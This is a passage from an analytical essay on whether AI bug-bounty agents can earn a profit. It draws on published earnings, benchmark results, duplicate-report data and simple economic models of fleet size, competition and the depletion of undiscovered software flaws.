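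The pair also had difficulty deciding how long the hackbot should search. Early versions stopped work on a target after twenty minutes. When the pair made the hackbot more persistent, it spent hours on sites with almost nothing to find, which would raise costs for an operator paying by the token. They then added a supervising agent that ended unpromising searches and had the hackbot continue with better ones.

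Running a model on one's own hardware makes long searches cheaper. PentesterLab (2026) describes a test by Eddie Zhang on phpIPAM, a network management program with a then-unpublished flaw. One autonomous agent missed the flaw after almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens. A local model that read the code file by file found it every time, using 120 million tokens. Reading 120 million tokens would cost about $600 at the $5 per million input tokens that Pesoli and colleagues list for Claude Opus 4.6. On a local machine, the extra cost is mostly electricity once the operator has bought the machine.

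### A hackbot with published bounties

Thacker and JD give the most useful earnings record for 2026. They list eleven bounties for their hackbot, ranging from $240 to $7,500 and totalling $38,326. They also report a $15,000 bounty, their largest, which is not on the list. Together these come to $53,326 in about five months, and many of their high and critical reports were still awaiting payment.

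They describe the economics as hundreds of dollars in tokens for thousands in bounties, and they think any skilled hacker could have achieved this since December 2025. They don't give a total cost. Even if they had spent as much as FireCompass, the five months would have cost $25,000 and left $13,000 to $28,000. At $60 an hour, $28,000 would pay for about 470 hours of work, or 11 hours a week from each of them. Building a hackbot and checking its reports could easily have taken longer.

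The eleven listed awards average $3,484, more than three times HackerOne's average. This hackbot did much better than FireCompass's, and the two differed more clearly in duplicates than in severity. Thacker and JD lost roughly a third of their genuine finds to competitors, while FireCompass lost three quarters. Programs rated 70% of Thacker and JD's findings high or critical, compared with 64% of FireCompass's rated reports, so severity doesn't seem to explain the better result.

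Human expertise probably accounts for some of that. Their break-in to a Google partner portal began with an access key that Thacker had collected during earlier research. The pair then noticed that some partner companies had let their web domains expire, so they bought one of the domains and used it to register as the company that had owned it. The agent found the last step, a request that promoted an ordinary administrator to a Google "super admin". A newly installed agent working alone would have lacked both the key and the pair's knowledge of how to use it, so the $53,326 is better read as the income of a small team with an agent than of an agent alone.

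Thacker and JD also report on another company's agent, Autonomous Cyber's FUZZ E, which earned two bounties, of $5,000 and $4,580, in one overnight run. A third finding was a duplicate. They included that night because its results were very unusual, so multiplying its earnings by 365 would give a meaningless annual total.

### From $96 to $250,000

Other operators using AI have earned almost nothing. *7 CVEs, $96, and the Market That Stopped Paying* (Alex, 2026) describes a system of nine agents built by a land surveyor who doesn't write code. In five months, the system produced 166 findings, which led to 74 submissions on six platforms and earned $96 in total, or $1.30 per submission. Seven of the flaws received CVE numbers, which identify them in a public catalogue but come with no payment.

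Alex blames a market overwhelmed by AI reports. Slow triage did hurt in some cases, because the maintainers of a plugin had fixed the flaw before anyone opened the report. But Thacker and JD collected tens of thousands of dollars over much the same months, so the market was still paying some people. Alex's choice of targets probably mattered a great deal, because several of the findings were in WordPress plugins, where rewards are low and many other people are also running scanners.

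Arga Reksapati, an Indonesian student who hunts with AI, falls between these cases. According to Elektroniktidningen's *”Vår” buggjägare äntligen lönad*, Reksapati's only payment was $3,700 for a flaw in Anthropic's code. Three flaws in curl, a widely used file-transfer tool, earned nothing because the project had recently stopped paying bounties. Several other reports were duplicates.

Cryptocurrency has produced the largest rewards. Grego AI, a startup, received $250,000 for finding a flaw in a blockchain protocol that could have let an attacker take $27.7 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI security startup Grego AI debuts, claims record $250,000 bounty* (2026). The company calls it the largest bounty for a flaw found entirely by AI. An event announcement, *The $250K Bug*, makes a similar claim about a $250,000 bounty for an agent built by Gabriel Balko and Harel Rom. Both claims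 come from people promoting their own work, and neither includes the agent's running costs.

A reward of that size would pay for 50 months of computing at FireCompass's rate. An agent with a 1 in 50 chance of winning one each month would therefore break even on average, but it would have a 36% chance of spending $250,000 over 50 months and winning nothing. A well-funded company can accept that risk, but an AI system that has to pay next month's server bill from this month's bounties probably can't.

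Skilled people with AI tools have a steadier way to earn. Miller's *Why the Best Researchers Are Thriving in the Age of AI* profiles Hacktus, a hunter who has made over $1 million on HackerOne from more than 1,500 valid reports, or roughly $670 per report. That is less than the $789 that FireCompass's agent needed to break even, but Hacktus can live on it because his main expense is his own time. Some work that used to take him three or four hours now takes an agent about fifteen minutes, and he handles the exploitation himself.

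Miller works in marketing at HackerOne, which benefits when hunters feel optimistic. Some of the million also predates capable agents, so the total doesn't measure what AI added. Even Hacktus has months with no income and judges his earnings by a three-month average.

### Why benchmark dollars are not income

*BountyBench* rebuilt 25 open-source systems when there was still little data on what hackbots earned. The systems contained 40 flaws that had earned people bounties of $10 to $30,485. In the "Detect" task, an agent received the code, a running copy of the system and any logins it needed, but no hint about the flaw. It had to write an exploit that worked on the vulnerable version and failed after the official fix.

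One flaw in Lunary, a platform for AI developers, let users delete other people's projects because the software never checked who owned them. A successful agent logged in as one user, deleted another user's project and confirmed that it was gone. The same exploit failed on the repaired version.

The best agent in *BountyBench*, OpenAI's Codex CLI running o3-high, solved 12.5% of the Detect tasks with up to three attempts at each. The bounties for those tasks were worth $3,720, and the tokens cost an estimated $123. A custom agent using the same model spent $368 and found nothing. The paper's final version tested ten agents instead of eight, but the top Detect score stayed the same.

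A return of $30 for every dollar of tokens looks far better than anything in the real records, mainly because the benchmark removes most of a bounty hunter's costs. Every system contained at least one flaw that someone had already judged worth paying for, so the agents never searched a target with nothing to find. Researchers had done the setup by hand, which could take tens of hours per system, and supplied the logins, on which Thacker and JD had spent so many of their tokens. Failed exploits didn't damage a hunter's reputation, and nobody had to check them by hand.

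The scoring also didn't exclude duplicates. The published total of $9,700 for Detect adds up the scores of all eight agents, so a flaw that two agents found counts twice. This double counting is more obvious in Patch, where agents had to repair a flaw they already knew about. Their combined total was $69,508, but three agents each repaired about 90% of the same set of flaws and scored around $14,000. A real platform would normally have paid only the first of them for each flaw.

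The benchmark could also understate what an agent can do. It didn't count real flaws outside the 40, and its models date from 2025. When the researchers told the agents which category of flaw to look for, the Detect total nearly doubled to $18,705. An operator could try the categories one by one, since there are fewer than 1,000, but each extra search would add to token costs.

As an example of real payments from a similar period, Prins cites PropertyGPT, an AI tool that found 12 previously unknown flaws and earned $8,256. Its average of $688 per flaw is close to the $744 average for the five flaws Codex CLI found in *BountyBench*. The benchmark's reward sizes were therefore realistic enough, but its costs and competition were not.

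### A yearly estimate for one agent

If FireCompass's quarter were typical and its accepted reports earned HackerOne's average, the agent would gross about $83,000 a year and spend $60,000. That would leave $23,000 if the $60,000 already includes human review. If it doesn't, review at the assumed rates would cost another $18,000 to $36,000, leaving between a $5,000 profit and a $13,000 loss.

Thacker and JD's bounties would total $92,000 to $128,000 over a year, depending on whether the $15,000 award is separate from the listed ones. If "hundreds for thousands" means that tokens cost a tenth of the bounties, they would keep $83,000 to $115,000 before paying themselves. If they instead spent as much on computing as FireCompass budgets, they would keep $32,000 to $68,000.

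One well-built agent could therefore plausibly make anything from a $13,000 loss to a $115,000 profit in a year. The upper figure leaves out the cost of two experts' work and assumes that their success continues. Successful operators are also more likely to publish their results, so the available records look better than the typical case. An agent without expert partners is closer to FireCompass's position, so a yearly profit of around $20,000 is a more reasonable guess than $100,000. If it chooses targets poorly, it could earn as little as Alex's system and lose nearly everything it spends.

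Even a gross income of $128,000 is only 0.14% of the reachable pool, using the middle estimate of $93 million. At this scale, duplicate reports and the agent's own costs would limit its earnings long before the size of the pool did.

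## Scaling from one agent to a fleet

If one agent can gross $128,000 a year, a thousand agents still can't gross $128 million, because the whole reachable pool is about $93 million. Average earnings per agent fall long before a fleet reaches that size, because copies of an agent find many of the same flaws and rivals report many of them first.

### Why copies find the same flaws

Suppose one agent finds flaw *i* with probability *pᵢ*. The probability that *N* independent agents all miss it is (1 − *pᵢ*)ᴺ, so the probability that at least one finds it is:

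**1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ**

Adding this up over every flaw gives the number of different flaws a fleet can expect to find, and only different flaws earn money.

A hypothetical company has 100 undiscovered flaws. Each agent has an 80% chance of finding each of the 10 easy flaws, a 20% chance of finding each of the 30 moderate ones, and a 1% chance of finding each of the 60 hard ones.

| Agents | Easy flaws found | Moderate | Hard | Total | Flaws per agent |
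|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 0.6 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 26.8 | 5.7 | 42.5 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 38.0 | 78.0 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 0.10 |

A thousand agents cost a thousand times as much as one but find only about seven times as many flaws. The operator can remove the fleet's own duplicates before filing reports but still pays for the repeated searches.

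Real copies do worse than this because they tend to miss the same things. Suppose each agent has a 20% chance of finding a certain flaw. If the agents succeed or fail independently, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten finds it. But the 20% could also come from a 25% chance that the model can recognise that kind of flaw and an 80% chance that each copy then finds it. In that case, the chance that at least one copy finds the flaw is only 25%, whether there are ten copies or a thousand.

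*Patch-to-PoC* (2026) shows how quickly repeated attempts can stop helping. An agent had to build working demonstrations of 100 Linux kernel flaws that developers had already patched. Two runs with identical settings solved 56 and 52 cases, but together they solved only 63. If the runs had been independent and the cases equally hard, the combined total would have been about 79. A third attempt at the failures solved one more case and later attempts solved none, leaving 36 unsolved.

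Searching for unknown flaws is more open-ended, so the results vary more from run to run. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical scans of Pillow, an image-processing library. Each scan reported between 125 and 147 suspected flaws, and all ten together reported 243 different ones. On average, the second scan added 32 and the third added 18. Ten scans produced less than twice as many findings as one, and many of the extra findings were probably doubtful. Of the findings where the model had judged the code faulty several times within a scan, 73% appeared in all ten scans, compared with 16% of those where it had done so only once.

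*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) found a similar split. Of the flaws that both the models and Snyk's own code scanner reported, 85% turned up in all five identical scans, compared with 14% of the models' other reports. Some of those other reports may be real flaws that Snyk's scanner missed, but if most are false alarms, running extra copies of an agent would mostly add reports to check rather than income.

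*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), which counts only confirmed flaws, reports results more favourable to running copies of an agent. Depending on the model, an average run found 68% to 91% of the flaws that two runs found together, so a second run added 10% to 47% to one run's total. That could be worth paying for on a rich target, but it is well short of doubling the income.

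### Mixing models and spreading out

An operator could reduce the overlap by using several different models. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), eight agents reviewed code changes that had introduced known flaws. The four best, which ran Grok 4.6, GPT-6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Opus 5.5, each found about 75% of the flaws. The top three together found about 90%, but would have found more than 98% if their misses had been independent. Adding the four weaker agents to the top four caught only one more flaw.

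Mixing models may help even less as they improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. These weren't security tests, so the evidence is indirect. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*, HackerOne's chief executive similarly argues that a hundred runs of one model produce "variations of one kind". HackerOne sells access to human hunters, so it has a commercial reason to take that view.

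Linux developers, who have less of a stake in the question, see the same overlap. Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, proposed telling people to treat any kernel bug they find with AI as already public. In the kernel security team's experience, several researchers find such bugs at once, often on the same day. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, complained of "enormous duplication" on the security mailing list (TechRadar, *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*) and blamed it on people using similar AI tools (Security Boulevard, *Torvalds Offers Guidance as AI Bug Reports Clog Up Linux Security Workflow*, 2026).

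Giving each agent a different target avoids most of the overlap within a fleet, but a large fleet would run out of targets. With the 231 open paying programs in the pwnkit audit, a fleet of a thousand would have about four agents per program. Many programs also pay too little to cover the cost of even one agent. Those outside HackerOne's top hundred paid an average of $16,000 a year each, so an agent that costs $60,000 would have to win every bounty at four of them to break even.

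### How rivals share the prize

Even if a fleet's agents never duplicated each other's work, they would still have to find flaws before outside rivals did. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) models each flaw as a race in which a hunter's chance of winning depends on its search effort relative to that of its rivals. The rivals include criminals, because once someone exploits a flaw, the company patches it, leaving nothing to report.

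A simpler version of this race is enough to estimate a fleet's profit. Suppose a fleet has *N* agents, its rivals have the equivalent of *M*, and every agent has the same chance per day of finding a given flaw. The fleet then reports the flaw first with probability *N*/(*N* + *M*). If the reachable pool is *B* and each agent costs *c* a year, the fleet's yearly profit is:

**profit = BN/(N + M) − cN**

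One more agent raises the fleet's winnings by about *BM*/(*N* + *M*)². The operator should keep adding agents until that gain falls to *c*, which happens at:

**best fleet size = √(BM/c) − M**

Putting this size back into the first formula gives the most that the fleet can keep:

**maximum profit = (√B − √(cM))²**

Both results hold only while *M* is below *B*/*c*. When *M* reaches *B*/*c*, the rivals' agents cost as much to run as the whole pool is worth, and the best fleet size is zero.

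Suppose *B* is $100 million, a little above the middle estimate of the reachable pool, and *c* is $60,000, FireCompass's budget for a year.

| Rival agents | Best fleet size | Gross earnings | Running costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 308 | $75.5M | $18.5M | $57.0M |
| 500 | 413 | $45.2M | $24.8M | $20.5M |
| 1,000 | 291 | $22.5M | $17.5M | $5.1M |
| 1,500 | 81 | $5.1M | $4.9M | $0.26M |
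| 1,667 | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

With 500 rivals, a single agent would gross about $200,000. A thousand agents would gross $66.7 million, 334 times as much, but would keep only $6.7 million after costs, a third of what the fleet of 413 would keep. Each agent beyond the 413th adds less than it costs, because part of what it wins would have gone to the rest of the fleet anyway.

An operator who looked only at the fleet's average earnings would miss this. The average agent in the fleet of 413 grosses about $110,000, nearly twice its cost, so the operator would keep adding agents and lose money on each new one.

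Nobody has counted *M*, but a single agent's income lets us estimate it roughly, because every agent in the model grosses *B*/(*N* + *M*). If an agent like FireCompass's grosses $83,000 a year, a $100 million pool supports the equivalent of about 1,200 agents. If an agent grosses $128,000, the upper figure for Thacker and JD's, the pool supports about 780. With those values of *M*, the best fleet would have 212 to 360 agents and keep $2.2 million to $9.9 million a year. Both incomes are extrapolations, so these results are only a rough guide.

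### What happens when rivals respond

The model's three most important assumptions are that all agents are equally fast, that the pool stays fixed and that rivals don't react to the fleet. The last is the least realistic, because when a fleet of 413 agents faces 500 rival agents, each rival agent also earns almost $50,000 a year after costs, so their operators have good reason to add more.

Oyama and colleagues assume free entry, so hunters keep joining until the next one would only break even. With a $100 million pool and agents costing $60,000 each, entry stops at 1,667 agents in total, and nobody makes a profit.

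Entry could stop earlier if only a few operators can build a good hackbot. Suppose *K* operators with equally good agents are the only ones competing for the pool *B*, and each chooses the fleet size that maximizes its profit, given the others' fleet sizes. Each operator then makes a profit of *B*/*K*². With a $100 million pool, two operators would make $25 million each, five would make $4 million each and ten would make $1 million each. If the number of operators doubled, the pool would have to quadruple to keep each operator's profit the same.

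Skill limited entry in the past. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* reviews data from 61 HackerOne programs and Facebook's program, where 7% of participants won 1,622 bounties and the other 93% won 2,523. On average, participants in the top group won more than eight times as many bounties as the rest, so the number of registered hunters is a poor guide to *M*.

Higher rewards don't necessarily attract many new hunters either. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) studied what happened after Google raised its top rewards by up to 200% in July 2024. The total number of newcomers didn't rise, but a few very productive hunters joined, possibly from other companies' programs. But the study ends before AI tools became common. An operator can now rent much of the skill that used to take years to learn, so entry is probably easier than in 2024.

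Agents also remove a limit on how much each competitor searches. In the model that Oyama and colleagues use, a hunter's costs rise with the square of effort, so working twice as hard costs four times as much. That is reasonable for a person, who gets tired, but a fleet's costs rise roughly in line with its size, so an operator can keep expanding it as long as the bounties cover the costs.

The pool of bounty money isn't fixed, because companies pay out more in total when hunters find flaws that nobody would otherwise have reported. After Google raised its rewards, the affected programs received about 13 more bugs a month, a rise of 37%, although Wang and colleagues couldn't firmly attribute the rise in the total to the higher rewards. HackerOne's payouts rose by 26% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, according to Help Net Security, and grew faster in the third quarter.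 A fleet's income therefore depends on how much the pool grows when the number of searchers jumps.

### The COVID-19 influx of hunters

Such a jump happened in the spring of 2020, when many people lost their jobs or went on leave and took up bug hunting. *The Simple Economics of an External Shock* (Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues, 2022) uses Bugcrowd's records of every report, including duplicates and reports to private programs, and compares March to May 2020 with the same months in 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2021 to remove seasonal effects. The number of active hunters was 72% higher than in 2019.

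| Bugcrowd, March to May | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports submitted | 21,157 | 53,098 | +151% |
| Valid reports, including duplicates | 9,525 | 25,864 | +172% |
| Different flaws found | 3,444 | 4,232 | +23% |
| Share of valid reports that came first | 36% | 16% | −55% |

The number of different flaws had also grown by 21% the year before, so the extra hunters may have added almost nothing. In public programs, valid reports rose from 5,417 to 17,429, while the number of different flaws rose only from 1,109 to 1,145. A fixed pool of flaws looks like a good approximation for public programs over a few months.

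These totals overstate the loss of income because they include disclosure programs, which reward hunters only with points. In paid programs alone, the share of valid reports that were the first to identify a flaw fell by 30%, and the average payment for a new flaw fell by 21%. Average earnings per valid report therefore fell by 45%.

Private programs gave some protection against duplicate reports. The number of active private programs grew by 91%, and most newcomers had no invitations to them, but the chance that a valid report was the first for its bug still fell from 57% to 37%. In public programs, it fell to 7%.

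The 2020 newcomers were people with their own habits and ideas about where to look. Searches by copies of one model would probably overlap more. But a capable agent might find flaws that inexperienced hunters could not, which would enlarge the pool. The study can't show which effect is larger for AI.

After returns fell and other work became available again, the people who had joined in spring 2020 submitted 89% fewer reports than a year earlier, and the share of valid reports that came first went back to between 36% and 37%. An operator of AI agents could also shut down those that lose money, but might keep them running if it expected models to become cheaper.

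### The surge of 2026

The growth in reports on HackerOne is now close to what Bugcrowd saw in 2020. HackerOne (2026) announced in April that submissions had reached a record in March, up 76% from a year earlier. In the third quarter, submissions were up 130% from a year earlier and 22% from the second quarter, according to Lee. October's volume was just below September's peak.

Payouts grew much more slowly than submissions in the first half of the year, so the average submission almost certainly earned less than before. In April, HackerOne said that about 25% of findings were confirmed as exploitable and that this rate had held steady, but its later figures show that valid reports have grown more slowly than submissions since January 2025. Kara Sprague, the chief executive, told Help Net Security that most of the other reports are duplicates, informative, out of scope or spam. She expects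 more competition to lower a hunter's chance of payment even where the advertised bounty stays the same.

As in 2020, the surge has affected public programs more than private ones. Lee attributes this to public programs being open to anyone with a tool to run. Open-source code also attracts many duplicate reports, so an agent working on targets that require no invitation or login faces the most overlap.

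Cryptocurrency platforms have had a similar year. Ng (2026) reports in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* that submissions to Immunefi rose by 136% in the first nine months of the year. Immunefi now has a tool that can flag a duplicate before the hunter submits it. This saves the hunter from a rejected report, but the agent has already spent money finding the flaw.

Some duplicates now also cost money to file. The team behind Firedancer, software that helps to run the Solana blockchain, requires hunters to destroy one SOL, Solana's currency, for each report they want considered for a bounty, even if it turns out to be a duplicate. At FireCompass's collision rate of 75%, an agent would destroy four SOL on average for every genuine report it filed first.

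### How unfixed flaws create duplicates

An agent can file a duplicate even when no rival is searching at the same time. A reported flaw stays in the live system until the company repairs it, so other agents can keep finding it but will earn nothing for reporting it.

Suppose a company receives 10 new valid reports a month and takes two months to fix each flaw. At any time it has 20 known flaws waiting for repair. If the system also contains 30 undiscovered flaws that are just as easy to find, 40% of an agent's genuine finds will be duplicates:

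**known flaws ÷ (known flaws + undiscovered flaws) = 20 ÷ 50 = 40%**

According to HackerOne, open valid reports on its platform rose by 131% from 2024 to 2026. If the backlog of the company in the example grew by the same percentage, it would go from 20 flaws to about 46, and 61% of the agent's finds would be duplicates. The real share could be higher, because the flaws that people have already reported tend to be the easy ones.

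HackerOne also says the average time to fix a flaw fell from 135 days to 62. Faster repairs should shrink a backlog unless reports arrive much faster, but valid reports grew by only about 17% over two years. The likely explanation is that the average covers only flaws that companies have fixed. A flaw that has been open for two years wouldn't count until someone closed it, and in the meantime every new agent could find it again.

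More AI reports will probably make this worse. In HackerOne's survey, 70% of security leaders said confirmed findings were arriving faster than their teams could fix them. Triage is speeding up, and Lee says HackerOne validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours in October. An operator who gets a quick verdict can at least stop searching a target full of known flaws, but those flaws remain in the system.

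An operator can avoid some of these duplicates by recording every flaw the fleet has reported and every duplicate verdict it has received. A large fleet has an advantage because after one agent's report is rejected as a duplicate, all the others can avoid reporting the same flaw. But the operator can't see what people outside the fleet have reported, since companies rarely publish flaws before fixing them.

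### What speed is worth

A faster agent collides less often because it reports more flaws before anyone else. In the contest model, finding flaws *k* times as fast as rivals at the same cost has the same effect on profit as dividing the cost per agent by *k*, so the maximum profit becomes (√*B* − √(*cM*/*k*))². The next table uses the same $100 million pool and $60,000 cost, with 1,500 rivals.

| Speed compared with rivals | Best fleet size | Yearly profit |
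|---|---|---|
| 10% slower | 0 | $0 |
| Equal | 81 | $0.26M |
| 10% faster | 144 | $0.91M |
| Twice as fast | 368 | $10.8M |

A 10% advantage more than triples the profit, and a 10% disadvantage eliminates it. In a crowded market, an operator would therefore gain more from a slightly better agent than from hundreds of extra copies.

An agent that finds a flaw first can still lose the reward if its operator is slow to file the report. If rivals take an average of *T* days to find the same flaw and the operator waits *d* days before filing, the chance of losing the reward is 1 − e^(−*d*/*T*). On a quiet target where *T* is five days, a one-day wait loses 18% of the rewards, and an eight-hour wait loses 6%. Where *T* is one day, as it may be for popular open-source code, the losses are 63% and 28%. Losses like these are why FireCompass's queue for human review could have been so expensive.

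A better agent also finds flaws that its rivals miss, which matters more than speed on targets that many people have already searched. In the code review study, nearly all the agents found at least nine in ten of the easy flaws. Of the flaws that only a few agents found, the top four found about half, while the others found at most one in five. The weaker agents therefore mostly found flaws that the other agents could find too, and on a real platform many of their reports would be duplicates.

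The human hunters on Bugcrowd differed in a similar way. In 2020, 48% of the valid reports from people who had joined in 2017 were the first to describe the bug, compared with 7% for those who joined in 2020. Part of the gap arose because veterans were invited to private programs, where they had fewer rivals, and because weaker hunters had given up in earlier years. HackerOne now gives priority in triage to hunters with a record of valid, new findings, so newcomers wait longer for a verdict and their money, even when they reported first.

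A new model can provide this kind of advantage immediately. With the same tools and settings, GPT-6 Sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, and missed only four that the older model had found. An operator who got the newer model first could collect bounties on many such flaws with little competition. Once rivals had it too, further finds of that kind would be duplicates.

Suppose a new model makes a fleet twice as fast as 1,500 rivals for three months before they catch up. If the operator adjusts the fleet's size accordingly, the year's profit is about $2.9 million, $2.7 million of it from the first three months.

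## Allowing for the depletion of undiscovered bugs

The fleet calculations treated the bounty pool as a fixed yearly sum. But a flaw normally earns only one bounty, and nobody can report it again after the company fixes it. If agents find flaws faster than programmers create them, a fleet could earn less in later years than in its first.

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, distinguishes the stock of flaws that built up over decades in old software from the flow of new ones as software changes. It describes bug bounties as a way to deal with the flow. Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave more than fifty organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, is an attempt to clear the stock. A fleet of agents can earn from both, but the stock can run out, while new flaws will keep appearing as long as people change their code.

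### A model of stock and inflow

Let *S* be the number of undiscovered flaws in software that has a bounty program, and *f* the number of new flaws that fresh code adds each month. Outsiders find flaws at a monthly rate of *h* times the stock, and the companies themselves find them at a rate of *d* times the stock. The stock then changes each month by:

**change in S = f − (h + d) × S**

It stops changing when finds equal the inflow, which happens at *S* = *f*/(*h* + *d*). Since outsiders find *h* × *S* flaws a month, their long-run monthly finds are:

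**f × h/(h + d)**

Suppose new code adds 1,000 flaws a month, no company searches its own software (*d* = 0), and outsiders find flaws at a monthly rate of *h* = 0.05. The stock settles at 20,000 flaws, and outsiders find 1,000 a month. AI agents then raise *h* to 0.20. Finds jump to 4,000 a month because the stock is still 20,000, but new code adds only 1,000. The stock shrinks, and monthly finds fall back towards 1,000 with a time constant of 1/(*h* + *d*), or five months, so the gap closes by about 63% every five months.

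Hunters eventually find the same 1,000 flaws a month as before, despite searching four times as fast. They gain a one-off surplus of 15,000 flaws as the stock falls from 20,000 to 5,000, and they collect about nine tenths of it in the first year.

If the companies start searching at the same moment, with *d* = 0.60, the stock settles at only 1,250. In the long run, outsiders find 250 flaws a month and the companies find the other 750.

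| Months after the search speeds up | Outsiders' monthly finds, no company search | Outsiders' monthly finds, *d* = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 2,650 | 590 |
| 6 | 1,900 | 280 |
| 12 | 1,270 | 250 |
| 24 | 1,020 | 250 |

Doubling *h* raises outsiders' long-run finds only if the company also searches. With *d* at 0.60, doubling *h* from 0.20 to 0.40 raises those finds from 250 to 400, because hunters find some flaws that the company would otherwise have found first.

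This depletion model treats all flaws as equally easy to find. In practice, hunters find the easy ones first, so discoveries would fall quickly, then more slowly. A better AI model can also find flaws that earlier ones missed, which affects hunters in the same way as a sudden addition to the stock of flaws, even if nobody has written new code.

### Are the bugs running out?

Microsoft's monthly security updates don't suggest that its software is running out of flaws. The March figure below comes from CyberScoop, those for April to September from Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Shatters Patch Tuesday Record With 974 CVE Fixes in September 2026* (2026), and the last two from Otto's *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday* (2026).

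| Month in 2026 | Flaws Microsoft fixed |
|---|---|
| March | 83 |
| April | 164 |
| May | 120 |
| June | 200 |
| July | 570 |
| August | 400 |
| September | 974 |
| October | 1,413 |
| November | 1,094 |

November's total was 23% below October's, but August's was 30% below July's and the next month set a record. One lower month says little.

The curl project, which ended its bounty in January, has had a similar year. Its June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, which Stenberg, the project's founder, called a record for a single release. The next release fixed nine, and Stenberg (2026) then announced 22 for October. The maintainers had taken July off and accepted no reports, so the dip to nine probably had little to do with how many flaws were left to find.

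Chrome's figures look more like those of a shrinking stock of bugs. Google fixed 429 flaws in Chrome 149 and about 640 in Chrome 150, and the total of 1,072 was more than in the previous 23 versions combined, according to SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace*. A release in July had 370 fixes, and Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 213 in the November 3 release. Google now releases versions more often, so fixes have less time to accumulate between them, which could explain a good part of the fall.

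These counts can't settle the question, because finds depend on *h* × *S* and rise when either factor does. In the worked example, outsiders' finds peaked in the month when the stock started to shrink. For finds to climb over many months, as Microsoft's did between March and October despite falls in May and August, the search must keep getting faster or better, or programmers must be adding flaws faster than before. All of these are plausible for 2026.

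Microsoft's totals allow a rough minimum estimate of its stock of undiscovered flaws. According to Krebs on Security, Microsoft had fixed more than 5,100 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, compared with about 100 a month a year earlier. If its programmers were adding flaws at that earlier rate of 100 a month, Microsoft removed about 4,000 more than they added in 2026, so the stock in January was at least 4,000. Anywhere from a few hundred to many tens of thousands could remain. If programmers had been adding flaws faster than anyone found them, the stock has shrunk by less.

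#### Many of the extra finds may not be worth paying for

Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable told CyberScoop (2026) that AI is creating "larger haystacks" without finding more needles. About 95,000 flaws from all vendors received CVE numbers in 2026 by mid-November, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA added only 217 entries to its list of flaws that attackers use. Companies pay for many flaws that no attacker ever exploits, so this ratio matters less to bounty hunters than it might to defenders. But it suggests that companies could become much pickier about which flaws they pay for.

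The maintainers of curl have already tightened their definition of a vulnerability. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes how Anthropic's free scanning service sent them 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once in November. Of these, 41 identified real problems, but under the new definition the maintainers accepted only five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and treated the other 36 as ordinary bugs. Stenberg explains that AI tools now combine curl's options in ways that no real user would, and that the number of possible combinations is almost infinite.

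A fleet of agents' earnings therefore depend on how many of the remaining flaws qualify for payment, and a company can reduce that number by narrowing its definition of an eligible flaw. Even if curl reinstated its bounty, an agent could keep finding bugs in it for years without finding any that qualify.

### The older dispute about depletion

*Is finding security holes a good idea?* (Rescorla, 2005) examined the vulnerability records of several operating systems and found no clear sign that discoveries slowed as the software aged. Rescorla argued that if there are so many flaws that finding some barely reduces the number left, publishing them may help attackers more than it helps users. The same result would be good for bounty hunters, because it implies that they would not run out of flaws to find.

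Ozment and Schechter replied in *Milk or Wine* (2006) with a closer study of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its attention to security, covering fifteen versions over seven and a half years. They traced each reported flaw to the version that introduced it, which let them separate out the flaws already present when the study began. Those made up 62% of the total. People reported them less often over time, but the decline was slow, with a median lifetime for these flaws of at least 2.6 years.

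In the stock-and-inflow model, a median lifetime of 2.6 years corresponds to a combined discovery rate of about 0.022 a month. At that rate, a fixed set of old flaws shrinks by only 23% in a year, and a researcher with a short, noisy record could easily miss the decline. So Rescorla's failure to find depletion is compatible with Ozment and Schechter's success in finding it in OpenBSD. I put more weight on the OpenBSD result, because totals that mix old and new flaws can stay level while the old ones disappear.

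The falling rate of discovery in OpenBSD meant that people were running out of flaws they could find with the methods of the time, but other flaws remained. Mythos has since found one that was 27 years old, so it had been there for most of the period the study covered.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has revived the hope that bugs can be exhausted. Bobby Holley, its chief technology officer for Firefox, calls the defects "finite" and says defenders can "finally find them all", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, the security writer Schneier says he thinks code can't be made flawless but could be made free of easily findable vulnerabilities. Even that would make most hackbots unprofitable, because their earnings come from flaws that are cheap to find.

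### Telling a large stock from a shrinking one

#### The age of the bugs

In *Approaching zero bugs?*, Stenberg (2026) proposes looking at how old flaws are when people find them. If the tools find nearly every flaw, new reports should soon concern only recent code.

In the model, the average age of the flaws that people find settles at 1/(*h* + *d*). That is 20 months at a combined rate of 0.05 a month, five months at 0.20, and little more than one month at 0.80. For curl, Stenberg, posting as bagder, put the average age at eight years, and one flaw reported in 2026 had been there for almost 25. An average of eight years implies a discovery rate of about 0.01 a month, but that average covers curl's whole history, so it reflects past searches more than the current one.

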